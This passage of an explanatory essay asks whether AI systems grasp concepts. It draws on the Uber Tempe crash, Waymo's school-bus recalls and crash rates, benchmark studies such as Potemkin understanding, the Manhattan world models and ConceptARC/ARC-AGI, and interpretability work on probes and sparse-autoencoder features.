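By the time it did, the car could no longer steer around her, and braking hard enough to avoid her would have exceeded the permitted 7 metres per second squared. As Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, the software then suppressed braking for one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert during that second. Afterwards it still couldn't prevent the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as it could just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

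The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

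This finding affects how the Tempe crash can be used as evidence about machine understanding. The operator had the concept of a person, but she couldn't use it to recognise the pedestrian while she was looking away from the road.

### A missing concept or a gap in the specification

One reading of the crash is that Uber's software had no concept of a person. Someone with that concept expects people to cross roads wherever it suits them, and knows that a woman with a bicycle remains the same woman, moving in the same direction, even if an observer is unsure what to call her. The software was not built with either expectation.

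The later analysis in the NTSB's report separates two problems. The system failed to identify the woman as a pedestrian, and it also had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk to assign to her. An earlier sentence in the report attributes the first problem to the lack of a crosswalk where she was crossing. That seems to support an even stronger version of the reading above, in which Uber's "pedestrian" class covered only people in places where pedestrians are supposed to be. But the later analysis fits the described design better, since the software could predict such a crossing for someone it had consistently classed as a pedestrian.

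The other reading is that Uber's engineers left jaywalking out of the software, even though the company knew that people cross away from crosswalks. It trained operators to expect jaywalkers, operators reported meeting them, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. After the crash, the engineers added jaywalking to the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. They also made the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and removed the one-second suppression of braking.

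Uber then reran the crash in simulation with the updated software. It reported that the software classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that ordinary engineering could fix the fault, but weaker evidence about how the software would handle other unexpected situations, because Uber tested it on the crash that had exposed the problem.

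A simulation by Volvo further supports the specification reading. The SUV came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Automatic emergency braking is much simpler than Uber's system and is unlikely to have a richer concept of a person, so a car could probably have avoided this crash without one.

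The specification reading therefore explains the crash better, but it doesn't show that the software had a concept of a person. In a modular system, engineers have to anticipate what should follow from "pedestrian", and if they forget a consequence, the system may lack it. Someone who has the concept can work out many of those consequences for herself. We would expect a gap like Uber's in a system without the concept, but a system with the concept could also crash if its sensors or brakes failed.

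Further tests could distinguish between these readings. Engineers could replay the Tempe data with the label fixed at "pedestrian" from the first detection. If the old software then predicted the crossing and braked in time, the fault would lie in classification and in the rule about tracking history. Engineers could also show the system the same person with and without a painted crosswalk. The crosswalk should affect how likely she is to step out, but not whether the system classifies her as a person.

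A more demanding test would use cases the engineers had not planned for, such as someone pushing a wardrobe on a trolley, someone crawling after a dropped phone, or a ball rolling out from between parked cars with no child yet in sight. If the system handles most of these without further work, its "pedestrian" has links that carry over to new situations, as a concept should, rather than being a list of special cases that each need a separate repair.

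### Systems that learn what to expect of people

Developers have since replaced many hand-designed links with learned ones. In an end-to-end system, a neural network takes in sensor data and produces the car's path or its controls. Engineers train the network as a whole, largely on recordings of driving. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software for city streets to this approach with version 12, in 2024, and said the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code.

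A network of this kind doesn't have to produce the label "pedestrian". It may slow down for a woman with a bicycle because drivers in its training recordings slowed down in similar scenes. Its designers don't have to anticipate jaywalking, provided the recordings contain enough of it. But when the network fails, an investigator can't look up the rule responsible, the way the NTSB could with Uber's rule about tracking history.

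Other developers have added language to their driving systems. A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text so that it can describe a scene or answer questions about it. In 2024 the British company Wayve presented LINGO-2, which gives a commentary as it drives and can answer questions about the road. The same year Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published a research model called EMMA. It is built on Google's Gemini and writes out the objects it detects and the path the car should take. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, produces a planned path and a short explanation of what is causing the manoeuvre.

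These models can describe people in far more detail than Uber's four labels could, such as whether someone is looking at a phone, waiting for a gap in the traffic or walking with a child. They have also been trained on other text and images, so a person pushing a wardrobe need not be an entirely new case. If a model used what it learned from that training to plan its driving, it would be much harder to argue that its "pedestrian" is only a label.

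But a correct description doesn't show that the model used it to plan its path. A model could write "slowing for the pedestrian" because such sentences accompany such scenes in its training data, while something else in the image controls the speed. Nvidia rewarded agreement between the explanation and the planned path during part of the training, which suggests that the two may not reliably agree without it. Even if they always agreed, both could have a common cause, without the explanation affecting the path. A better test is to change the explanation, for example by removing the pedestrian from it, and see whether the path changes too.

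### Stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis in several US cities provide a much larger record, although they use the company's fifth-generation driving system, not EMMA. Regulators are investigating several kinds of failure, and those involving school buses are the most informative about how the system acts on a label. When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers generally have to stop and wait.

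On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency, which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation in October, and by December Waymo had decided to recall the software of 3,067 vehicles.

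Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes drive on because its software determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

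Here the car stopped for the bus and then made its mistake, whereas in Tempe the software never reached the right label. A bus extends its stop arm to hold traffic back while children get on and off, and anyone who knows that also knows that a waiting car isn't in the bus's way. The software evidently didn't make that connection when it mattered, so these cases support the missing-concept reading better than Tempe does. Waymo reported that the system "reasoned" that it should proceed, the kind of word McDermott warned about. One priority outweighing another would be enough to explain the facts Waymo described.

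In November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that stopped the system from prioritising avoiding obstruction over waiting for the school bus. This corrects the ranking, but it doesn't require the system to link a stop arm with children.

The violations continued after the update, though not always for the same reason. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan wrongly answered "No", so the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB later added another passing in Austin, on 25 March, to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school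 bus* (2026).

Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, and that officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers. Those drivers know what a child is, but they may have been impatient, not looking, or confused about the law. Illegally passing a school bus is therefore poor evidence that a driver lacks the concept of a child, and the recall report is informative only because it gives the reason the software did so.

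NHTSA has since opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. In one of the 19 violations that Austin's school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

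Another investigation concerns a Waymo car that hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the collision caused minor injuries. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was appropriately cautious in those circumstances. A careful driver would infer from the school, the hour and the parked cars that a child might run out, and would slow down before seeing one. It is not yet known whether the car did so, or whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision.

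### What crash rates can establish

Researchers compare crash rates over long distances to learn how well a system usually deals with pedestrians, since a few failures can't show this. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to the end of January 2025. Its human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and matches Waymo's driving by vehicle type, road type and location.

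The study found a statistically significant reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Much Safer* (2025) quotes Waymo's figure of 92% fewer such crashes. For injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where there were more events to compare, the study found a 96% reduction, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

Waymo has continued the count on its website. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, whoever was at fault. The benchmark for human drivers over the same distance is about 93 such crashes, so Waymo's rate was 93% lower.

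Seven crashes is a small count, so chance could have affected it noticeably. The exact Poisson method, a standard calculation for counts of rare events that Waymo uses for its own crash rates, gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 14 crashes over that distance. If the benchmark of 93 is right, that interval corresponds to a reduction of about 84% to 97%.

The human benchmark is uncertain too. Police don't hear about every injury, so Waymo raised the benchmark on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 63 crashes, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89% fewer. Waymo chose the method and publishes the results, which is a reason for caution. But it takes its crash data from reports it must file with NHTSA, and it lists the crashes so that other researchers can check its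 work. An error large enough to remove the whole difference seems unlikely.

These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's service is reliable around pedestrians in the conditions where it operates. They apply to the whole service, including its maps, its choice of streets and its remote staff. After the Santa Monica collision, a remote employee called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. When Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones in 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it had begun to update the software, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). It is sensible for a company to withdraw from conditions its cars can't handle, but its crash rate then doesn't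 measure how the cars would have performed in them.

A low crash rate also has several possible explanations. The cars may predict people's behaviour well because they represent what people want and can see. Or they may benefit mainly from having sensors that look in every direction, never being drunk or distracted, and slowing down for anything that moves near the road. Either explanation would account for avoiding many of the crashes that human drivers have, so a total of 7 against 93 doesn't show which is right.

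The cases that would best separate these explanations are strange and rare. If a particular kind of situation arises once in 500 million miles, there is a 58% chance that it never came up in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Some failures also don't affect the crash rate. The 12 citations in the school-bus recall involved no collisions, so someone looking only at injuries would have missed a fault that let cars drive past buses while children were boarding.

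To find out why the cars passed the buses, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to provide video of each incident, synchronized with the paths the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. If this didn't fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo was to add any other information about perception and planning that had influenced the decision. Waymo could supply the same information for incidents in which its cars avoided a pedestrian. This would show what the system had predicted before it braked, and whether those predictions depended on anything about people beyond their position and speed.

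## What controlled tests of concept use have found

In a laboratory, researchers can create unusual situations instead of waiting for them to arise on the road. To test whether a system has a concept, they keep the concept the same, change details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, the colours or the kind of task, and see whether the system still gets the answer right. A child who can count five apples but not five buttons has learned something about apples, but she can't yet count to five. Researchers can also do the reverse and change only the detail that determines the answer.

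### Two confounds

A system may pass such a test because its training data contained the answers, or fail for a reason unrelated to the concept. Keller and Eisenmann describe both problems in research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe.

In a standard test for children, one person puts an object away and leaves the room, and another moves it while she is gone. The child has to say where she will look for it when she returns. Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did as well as people on tests like this. But the tests came from earlier publications, which were probably in GPT-4's training data. When another group wrote tests from scratch, GPT-4 still did better than chance but scored about ten percentage points below people.

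The psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a detail instead. In the original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original but often gave the same answer for the transparent bag, as if it had memorised how the story usually ends. Pi and colleagues later found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the text explained that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. In those cases the model could apparently track beliefs but hadn't inferred what was visible.

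### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers assume that a student who can define a haiku knows what one is. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why this assumption is usually right. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and then make the same mistake when writing haikus, so a few good questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

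To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives each possible use of it a 1 if the use is valid and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation *f* that a human might have,

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*,

and no smaller set would do. In other words, a person who gets the keystone questions right has the whole concept right. Language models might misinterpret concepts in ways that no human does, so the same questions may not work for them. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. The name comes from the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress visitors.

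One study tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model had to define a concept, judge whether examples fit it, write examples that met set requirements, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had given a correct definition, they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

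The models got about 27% of the questions wrong when judging examples. The reported rate is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on this task so that pure guessing would score 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues use examples to argue that no one who understood the concepts would make such mistakes, but they don't report how often people make them. The argument is convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases. The bias examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about whether a stranger's post is an instance of it.

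Another of their tests avoids this problem because it doesn't need an expert's answer. The researchers had a model write an example of a concept, or something that wasn't an example, and then asked it in a separate conversation which of the two it was looking at. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two models trained to reason in steps before answering, were only about 2%. (Gemini 2.0 Flash also did well, at under 5%, so this kind of training can't be the only way to become consistent.)

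These low rates are the closest the study comes to a retest on better models, and they suggest that the incoherence was not a permanent feature of language models. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself but failed 52% of the editing tasks.

The study's highest failure rates are harder to interpret. In an automated version of the test, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its answers. The researchers had told it to make some of the answers slightly wrong. The average failure rate was 0.62, again with errors doubled, and even o3-mini's was 0.66. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, reasoning that a grader who understood the concept would always grade correctly. But teachers who understand long division sometimes miss a slip in a pupil's working,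 so the figure includes carelessness as well as misunderstanding. The models tested also all date from early 2025 or before.

### Directions without a map

A system may also learn to make good predictions about something without learning how it is arranged. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this by training transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east", and the networks never saw a map. After training, 96% to 99% of the routes they gave between new pairs of points were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

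A program can make legal moves at a high rate without keeping track of the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four, on a grid 1,000 rows high, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

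The researchers therefore looked at what the networks would accept after different routes to the same place. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets, and both are going to Grand Central, then any way onward that is open to one is open to the other. So if directions *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to the same corner with the same destination ahead, a network with a coherent map should satisfy

*L*(*s*₁) = *L*(*s*₂),

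where *L*(*s*) is the set of continuations that it treats as possible after *s*. On a scale on which 1 is perfect, the network that had trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. Another, which had trained on random wanderings through the city, scored 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the second network's routes, and it had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, and the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan. "When I turn right, I am given one map of Manhattan," Vafa told the Harvard Gazette, and said that turning left gave him a completely different one.

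The researchers showed why this might matter by forcing detours. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, only about two-thirds of the shortest-route network's journeys were still valid. At 10%, fewer than one in ten were. But for the network trained on random wanderings, 97% of journeys were valid even with a 50% chance of a random detour at each step. That network's routes had produced the impossible map, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a system fragile. Practice on unusual routes may be enough for many purposes.

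Other researchers have since returned to the Manhattan task with different methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that increasing the network from 12 layers to 48 improved its performance substantially, while widening the layers hardly helped, which suggests that some of the original failure came from the network's shape. The paper also uses journeys that need less long-range planning, so that bad planning is less likely to be mistaken for a bad map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same benchmark because predicting one step at a time can hide broken routes. Both papers treat the incoherent map as a problem that better training might solve.

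The Manhattan networks learned only directions, so they are weak evidence about general-purpose language models. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-4, on puzzles about which of three people sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 got every puzzle right when the clues settled the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 0.21 on the test that the Manhattan networks had failed. A person could make the same mistake, especially without pencil and paper, but the study doesn't include a human score. All eight models are from 2024 or earlier.

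### Orbits without a law

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity, which he could also apply to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them and apply it to other problems.

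They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of where planets would go next were almost perfect. Then they trained it a little further to give the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. A network that had already worked out something like this law should need only a few examples to get the rest right. The force predictions for our own solar system were poor. The researchers then used software to find the formula that best fitted the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they applied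 it to a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the set-up was largely to blame. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. The network therefore started with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it learned the order of the bins only roughly during training. Without accurate positions, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

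Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, with a little random noise to make them more robust, and varied how many past positions each network could use. When they looked inside a network that used 100 positions, they found accurate values for the size and shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account. A network that used only two had accurate values for the force, as in Newton's. The Keplerian network was better at predicting the planet's path over long periods, so training a network only to predict does not particularly favor the Newtonian approach.

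This is a strong reply to the claim that the original result shows transformers can't represent physical laws. It doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who asked whether a network would *use* the law on a new task. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat that test, and their solar systems were simpler.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the task on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 forces. Most of the answers were poor. However, the instructions didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and a physicist might not have guessed it. So although the models could presumably have stated Newton's law, this may not be another case of knowing a rule and failing to use it.

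### The right answer for the wrong reason

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced easier puzzles in the same style, grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A solver who has the concept should be able to solve all the puzzles in its group. People did far better than machines at first, and Mitchell's *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) still found a large gap between people and GPT-4.

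By 2025 the gap in scores had closed, at least for puzzles in text form. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models were solving the puzzles in the way the designers intended. The team, which includes Mitchell, gave 480 puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and had each model state its rule as well as draw the new grid.

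In one puzzle, each "before" grid contains several coloured objects, and in the "after" grid only the highest and lowest are gone. One person's rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave much the same rule. The text version of the puzzle represents each colour with an arbitrary number from 0 to 9. Gemini's stranger rule was to list the objects from smallest to largest, break ties by colour number, and delete the first two.

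Gemini's rule happens to fit every demonstration, because the objects that disappear there are also the first two on such a list. The coincidence didn't hold in the new grid, so Gemini deleted the wrong objects. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which didn't fit even the demonstrations.

A shortcut can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver must pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule involved finding the rarest colours and choosing the one with the second-smallest number, which happened to give the right answer for the new grid. Anyone who looked only at the answer would have concluded that Claude understood the concept of a middle.

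The table gives the results when models could also write and run computer code. The last column covers only correct answers, and its results for the models are for puzzles in text form.

| Solver | Correct, text | Correct, images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
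| People | not tested | 73.0% | about 7% |

This test is unusual in having a figure for human inconsistency. People got more than a quarter of the puzzles wrong, and some of their correct answers came with a rule that the designers hadn't intended. They still took shortcuts much less often than the models did, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rules for another 19% or so of people's correct answers, so the human figure of 7% is a minimum. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or wrong, which is very unlikely, the figure would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's.

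The comparison is also between people who saw pictures and models that read rows of numbers. People working from the numbers might notice patterns in them too. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. Their evidence does count against that assumption, because a rule that depends on arbitrary colour codes would stop working if the codes changed.

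With images the problem was almost the opposite, because the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid. The rule appeared in 40.0% of o3's responses, but only 29.2% of its grids were correct. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and a single wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. Judged by its scores alone, Gemini would seem to have almost no grasp of these concepts.

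*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models than Beger and colleagues did, using 1,600 new puzzles that couldn't have been in the models' training data. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten new grids to solve. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

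If the model had had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. If it had understood each puzzle either completely or not at all, the figure would have been 63%. The actual result lies between these, which suggests that the model had a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one for many others. It did best on puzzles about the centre of the grid (83% correct) and badly on those involving counting (33%) or judging whether things were the same (36%).

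Faulty puzzles don't explain much of this. In 69% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model. A shortage of examples may explain more. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network, with 18 million parameters, on the puzzles. With three demonstrations of each rule, it completely solved 2% of them. With 24, it completely solved 58%, more than any of the language models had. So the network could learn to apply most of the rules consistently, but it needed many more demonstrations than the three that the puzzles normally provide, which are supposed to be enough for people.

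Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so that others could repeat the work. Their results don't show how consistent the strongest commercial models of 2026 would be.

### New abstractions

ARC was meant to measure how well a system learns a new abstraction. For five years it was very difficult for AI. Beger and colleagues recount that a 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that could solve 85% of a hidden set of tasks, and that the winner solved about 54%. Soon afterwards, an early version of o3 scored 88% on a similar set. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set.

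The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the competitions, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, while the best AI models scored below 10%. In February 2026 Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was fast progress on puzzles that were supposed to be new, but a score can't show which rules the model used. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models have adapted too closely to the number code that both versions normally use for colours. If so, some of the progress was in reading ARC's format.

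ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games instead of puzzles with demonstrations. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The player has to work out both by experimenting, then apply what it has learned to harder levels. The score depends partly on how many actions the system needs compared with people. Shortcuts are harder to use in this format because there are no worked examples that a coincidental rule could fit, and a player with a wrong idea about the game soon wastes moves.

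People can solve all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 test. When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. On a single day in September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. A harness passes on what is on the screen and carries out the model's moves. Because a game can last hundreds of moves and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness also determines how much of the earlier play the model can still consult. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every company's models, so it treats 62.7% as the score to use in comparisons. The other harness used features that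 OpenAI had designed to manage the model's record of the game so far.

One interpretation is that Astra could work out the games all along, but the standard harness made it lose what it had learned. The lower score would then partly reflect a failure unrelated to the concept, like the errors about the transparent bag. People can use their memories when they play the games, so it seems fair to give a model a memory too. The other interpretation is that OpenAI's software did part of the work that the test was meant to measure, for example by selecting which observations were important enough to keep.

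Other tasks could help decide between them. If the same software, unchanged, also helps Astra in unfamiliar games and other kinds of long projects, it is a general memory and belongs to the system. If it helps only in games like these, it is closer to a tool for passing the test. Either way, 99.9% is a result for the model and its software together, and 62.7% is a great advance on the 0.50% of six months earlier. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. The ARC Prize Foundation added that it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence.

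### Breadth without consistency

Language models' failure to count coloured squares in these tests is strange given what they can do elsewhere. Keller and Eisenmann note that models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics. The problems are new each year, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In software, 63% of professional developers were already using AI tools in 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

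The Manhattan and orbit networks each learned only one kind of sequence, so their failures are weak evidence about a model trained on a wide range of data.

A system's ability to handle many domains could come from general understanding or from a separate method learned for each domain, much as a traveller with a phrasebook can order dinner and buy a ticket without being able to combine the phrases. Problems that the learned methods don't cover can help distinguish the two. Olympiad problems and the games in ARC-AGI-3 test this to some extent, and the models' results on them are hard to explain as a collection of memorised routines.

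Mancoridis and colleagues would still distrust success on a test made for humans. Their results are a good reason to check how a model uses a concept outside the test before relying on the model, but a weaker reason to say that it has no understanding. Someone who explains a rhyme scheme, misapplies it and notices the mistake has some grasp of rhyme, as we would normally say of a pupil.

Requiring perfect consistency would be too strict, because even people fall short of it on ConceptARC, where the puzzles are meant to be easy for them. A better measure is how much a system's performance drops when only surface details change, compared with how much people's does. On that measure, the models of 2025 were clearly less consistent than people at some simple visual concepts, and good open models still had serious gaps in 2026. Most of the other tests have no human figure for comparison.

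Breadth of this kind therefore seems to count as general understanding, though uneven and incomplete. A model may use a concept in a new proof but fail to transfer it from a row of numbers to a picture. This makes step 3 of inference A hard to defend for language models, because an ability can be uneven without being absent. A model's success in mathematics is also a poor guide to whether it will understand what a child near a parked bus is about to do.

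## What has been found inside trained networks

Beger and colleagues asked Claude for its rule as well as its answer, and discovered that it had used a coincidental rule to find the middle colour of a row. But the rule a model states may not be the one it used. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid this problem by examining the numbers inside a network while it works. If they find a concept there and show that the network uses it, they have evidence that test scores can't provide.

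### Finding a feature and changing it

When a network processes an input, each unit in a layer passes on a number, called its activation. A network usually represents far more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent many of them. The same unit might respond to both pedestrians and bicycles, for example. Researchers therefore look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units' activations, that gives a high value when a concept applies to the input and a low value when it doesn't. They call such a direction a feature.

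To find a feature for a concept they have chosen, researchers can train a probe. They feed in many inputs, some that involve the concept and some that don't, and record one layer's activations, **x**. A simple program then learns a weight for each unit, **w**, and a constant, *b*, so that

**w** · **x** + *b*

is positive when the concept applies and negative when it doesn't. (The dot stands for the same weighted sum that a unit computes.) If a layer has two units with activations 3 and 1, a probe with weights 1 and −2 and a constant of 0.5 gives 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it reports that the concept applies.

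If researchers don't know what to look for, they can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large stock. They then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way in 2024. One became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that alone could mean that it was a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks. Templeton's team had also checked that it reached its highest activations only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

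Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the network uses the feature. A pedestrian detector's activations probably differ between wet and dry roads, because wet roads reflect headlights. A probe could learn to predict the weather from them, even if the weather didn't affect where the detector drew its boxes. Researchers therefore also change the feature and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

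This shows that the feature affects what Claude writes, but the test is crude because it puts the network in a state that would never occur in normal use. A more informative test is to replace one concept with another and predict exactly what should change.

### Photographs, drawings and names

An early and famous finding concerned CLIP, a network that OpenAI announced at the start of 2021 and trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found single units in CLIP that responded to the same subject in very different forms, and compared them with neurons in the human brain. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 a human neuron that fired at pictures of the actress Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, at drawings of her and at her written name, but not at other famous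 actors.

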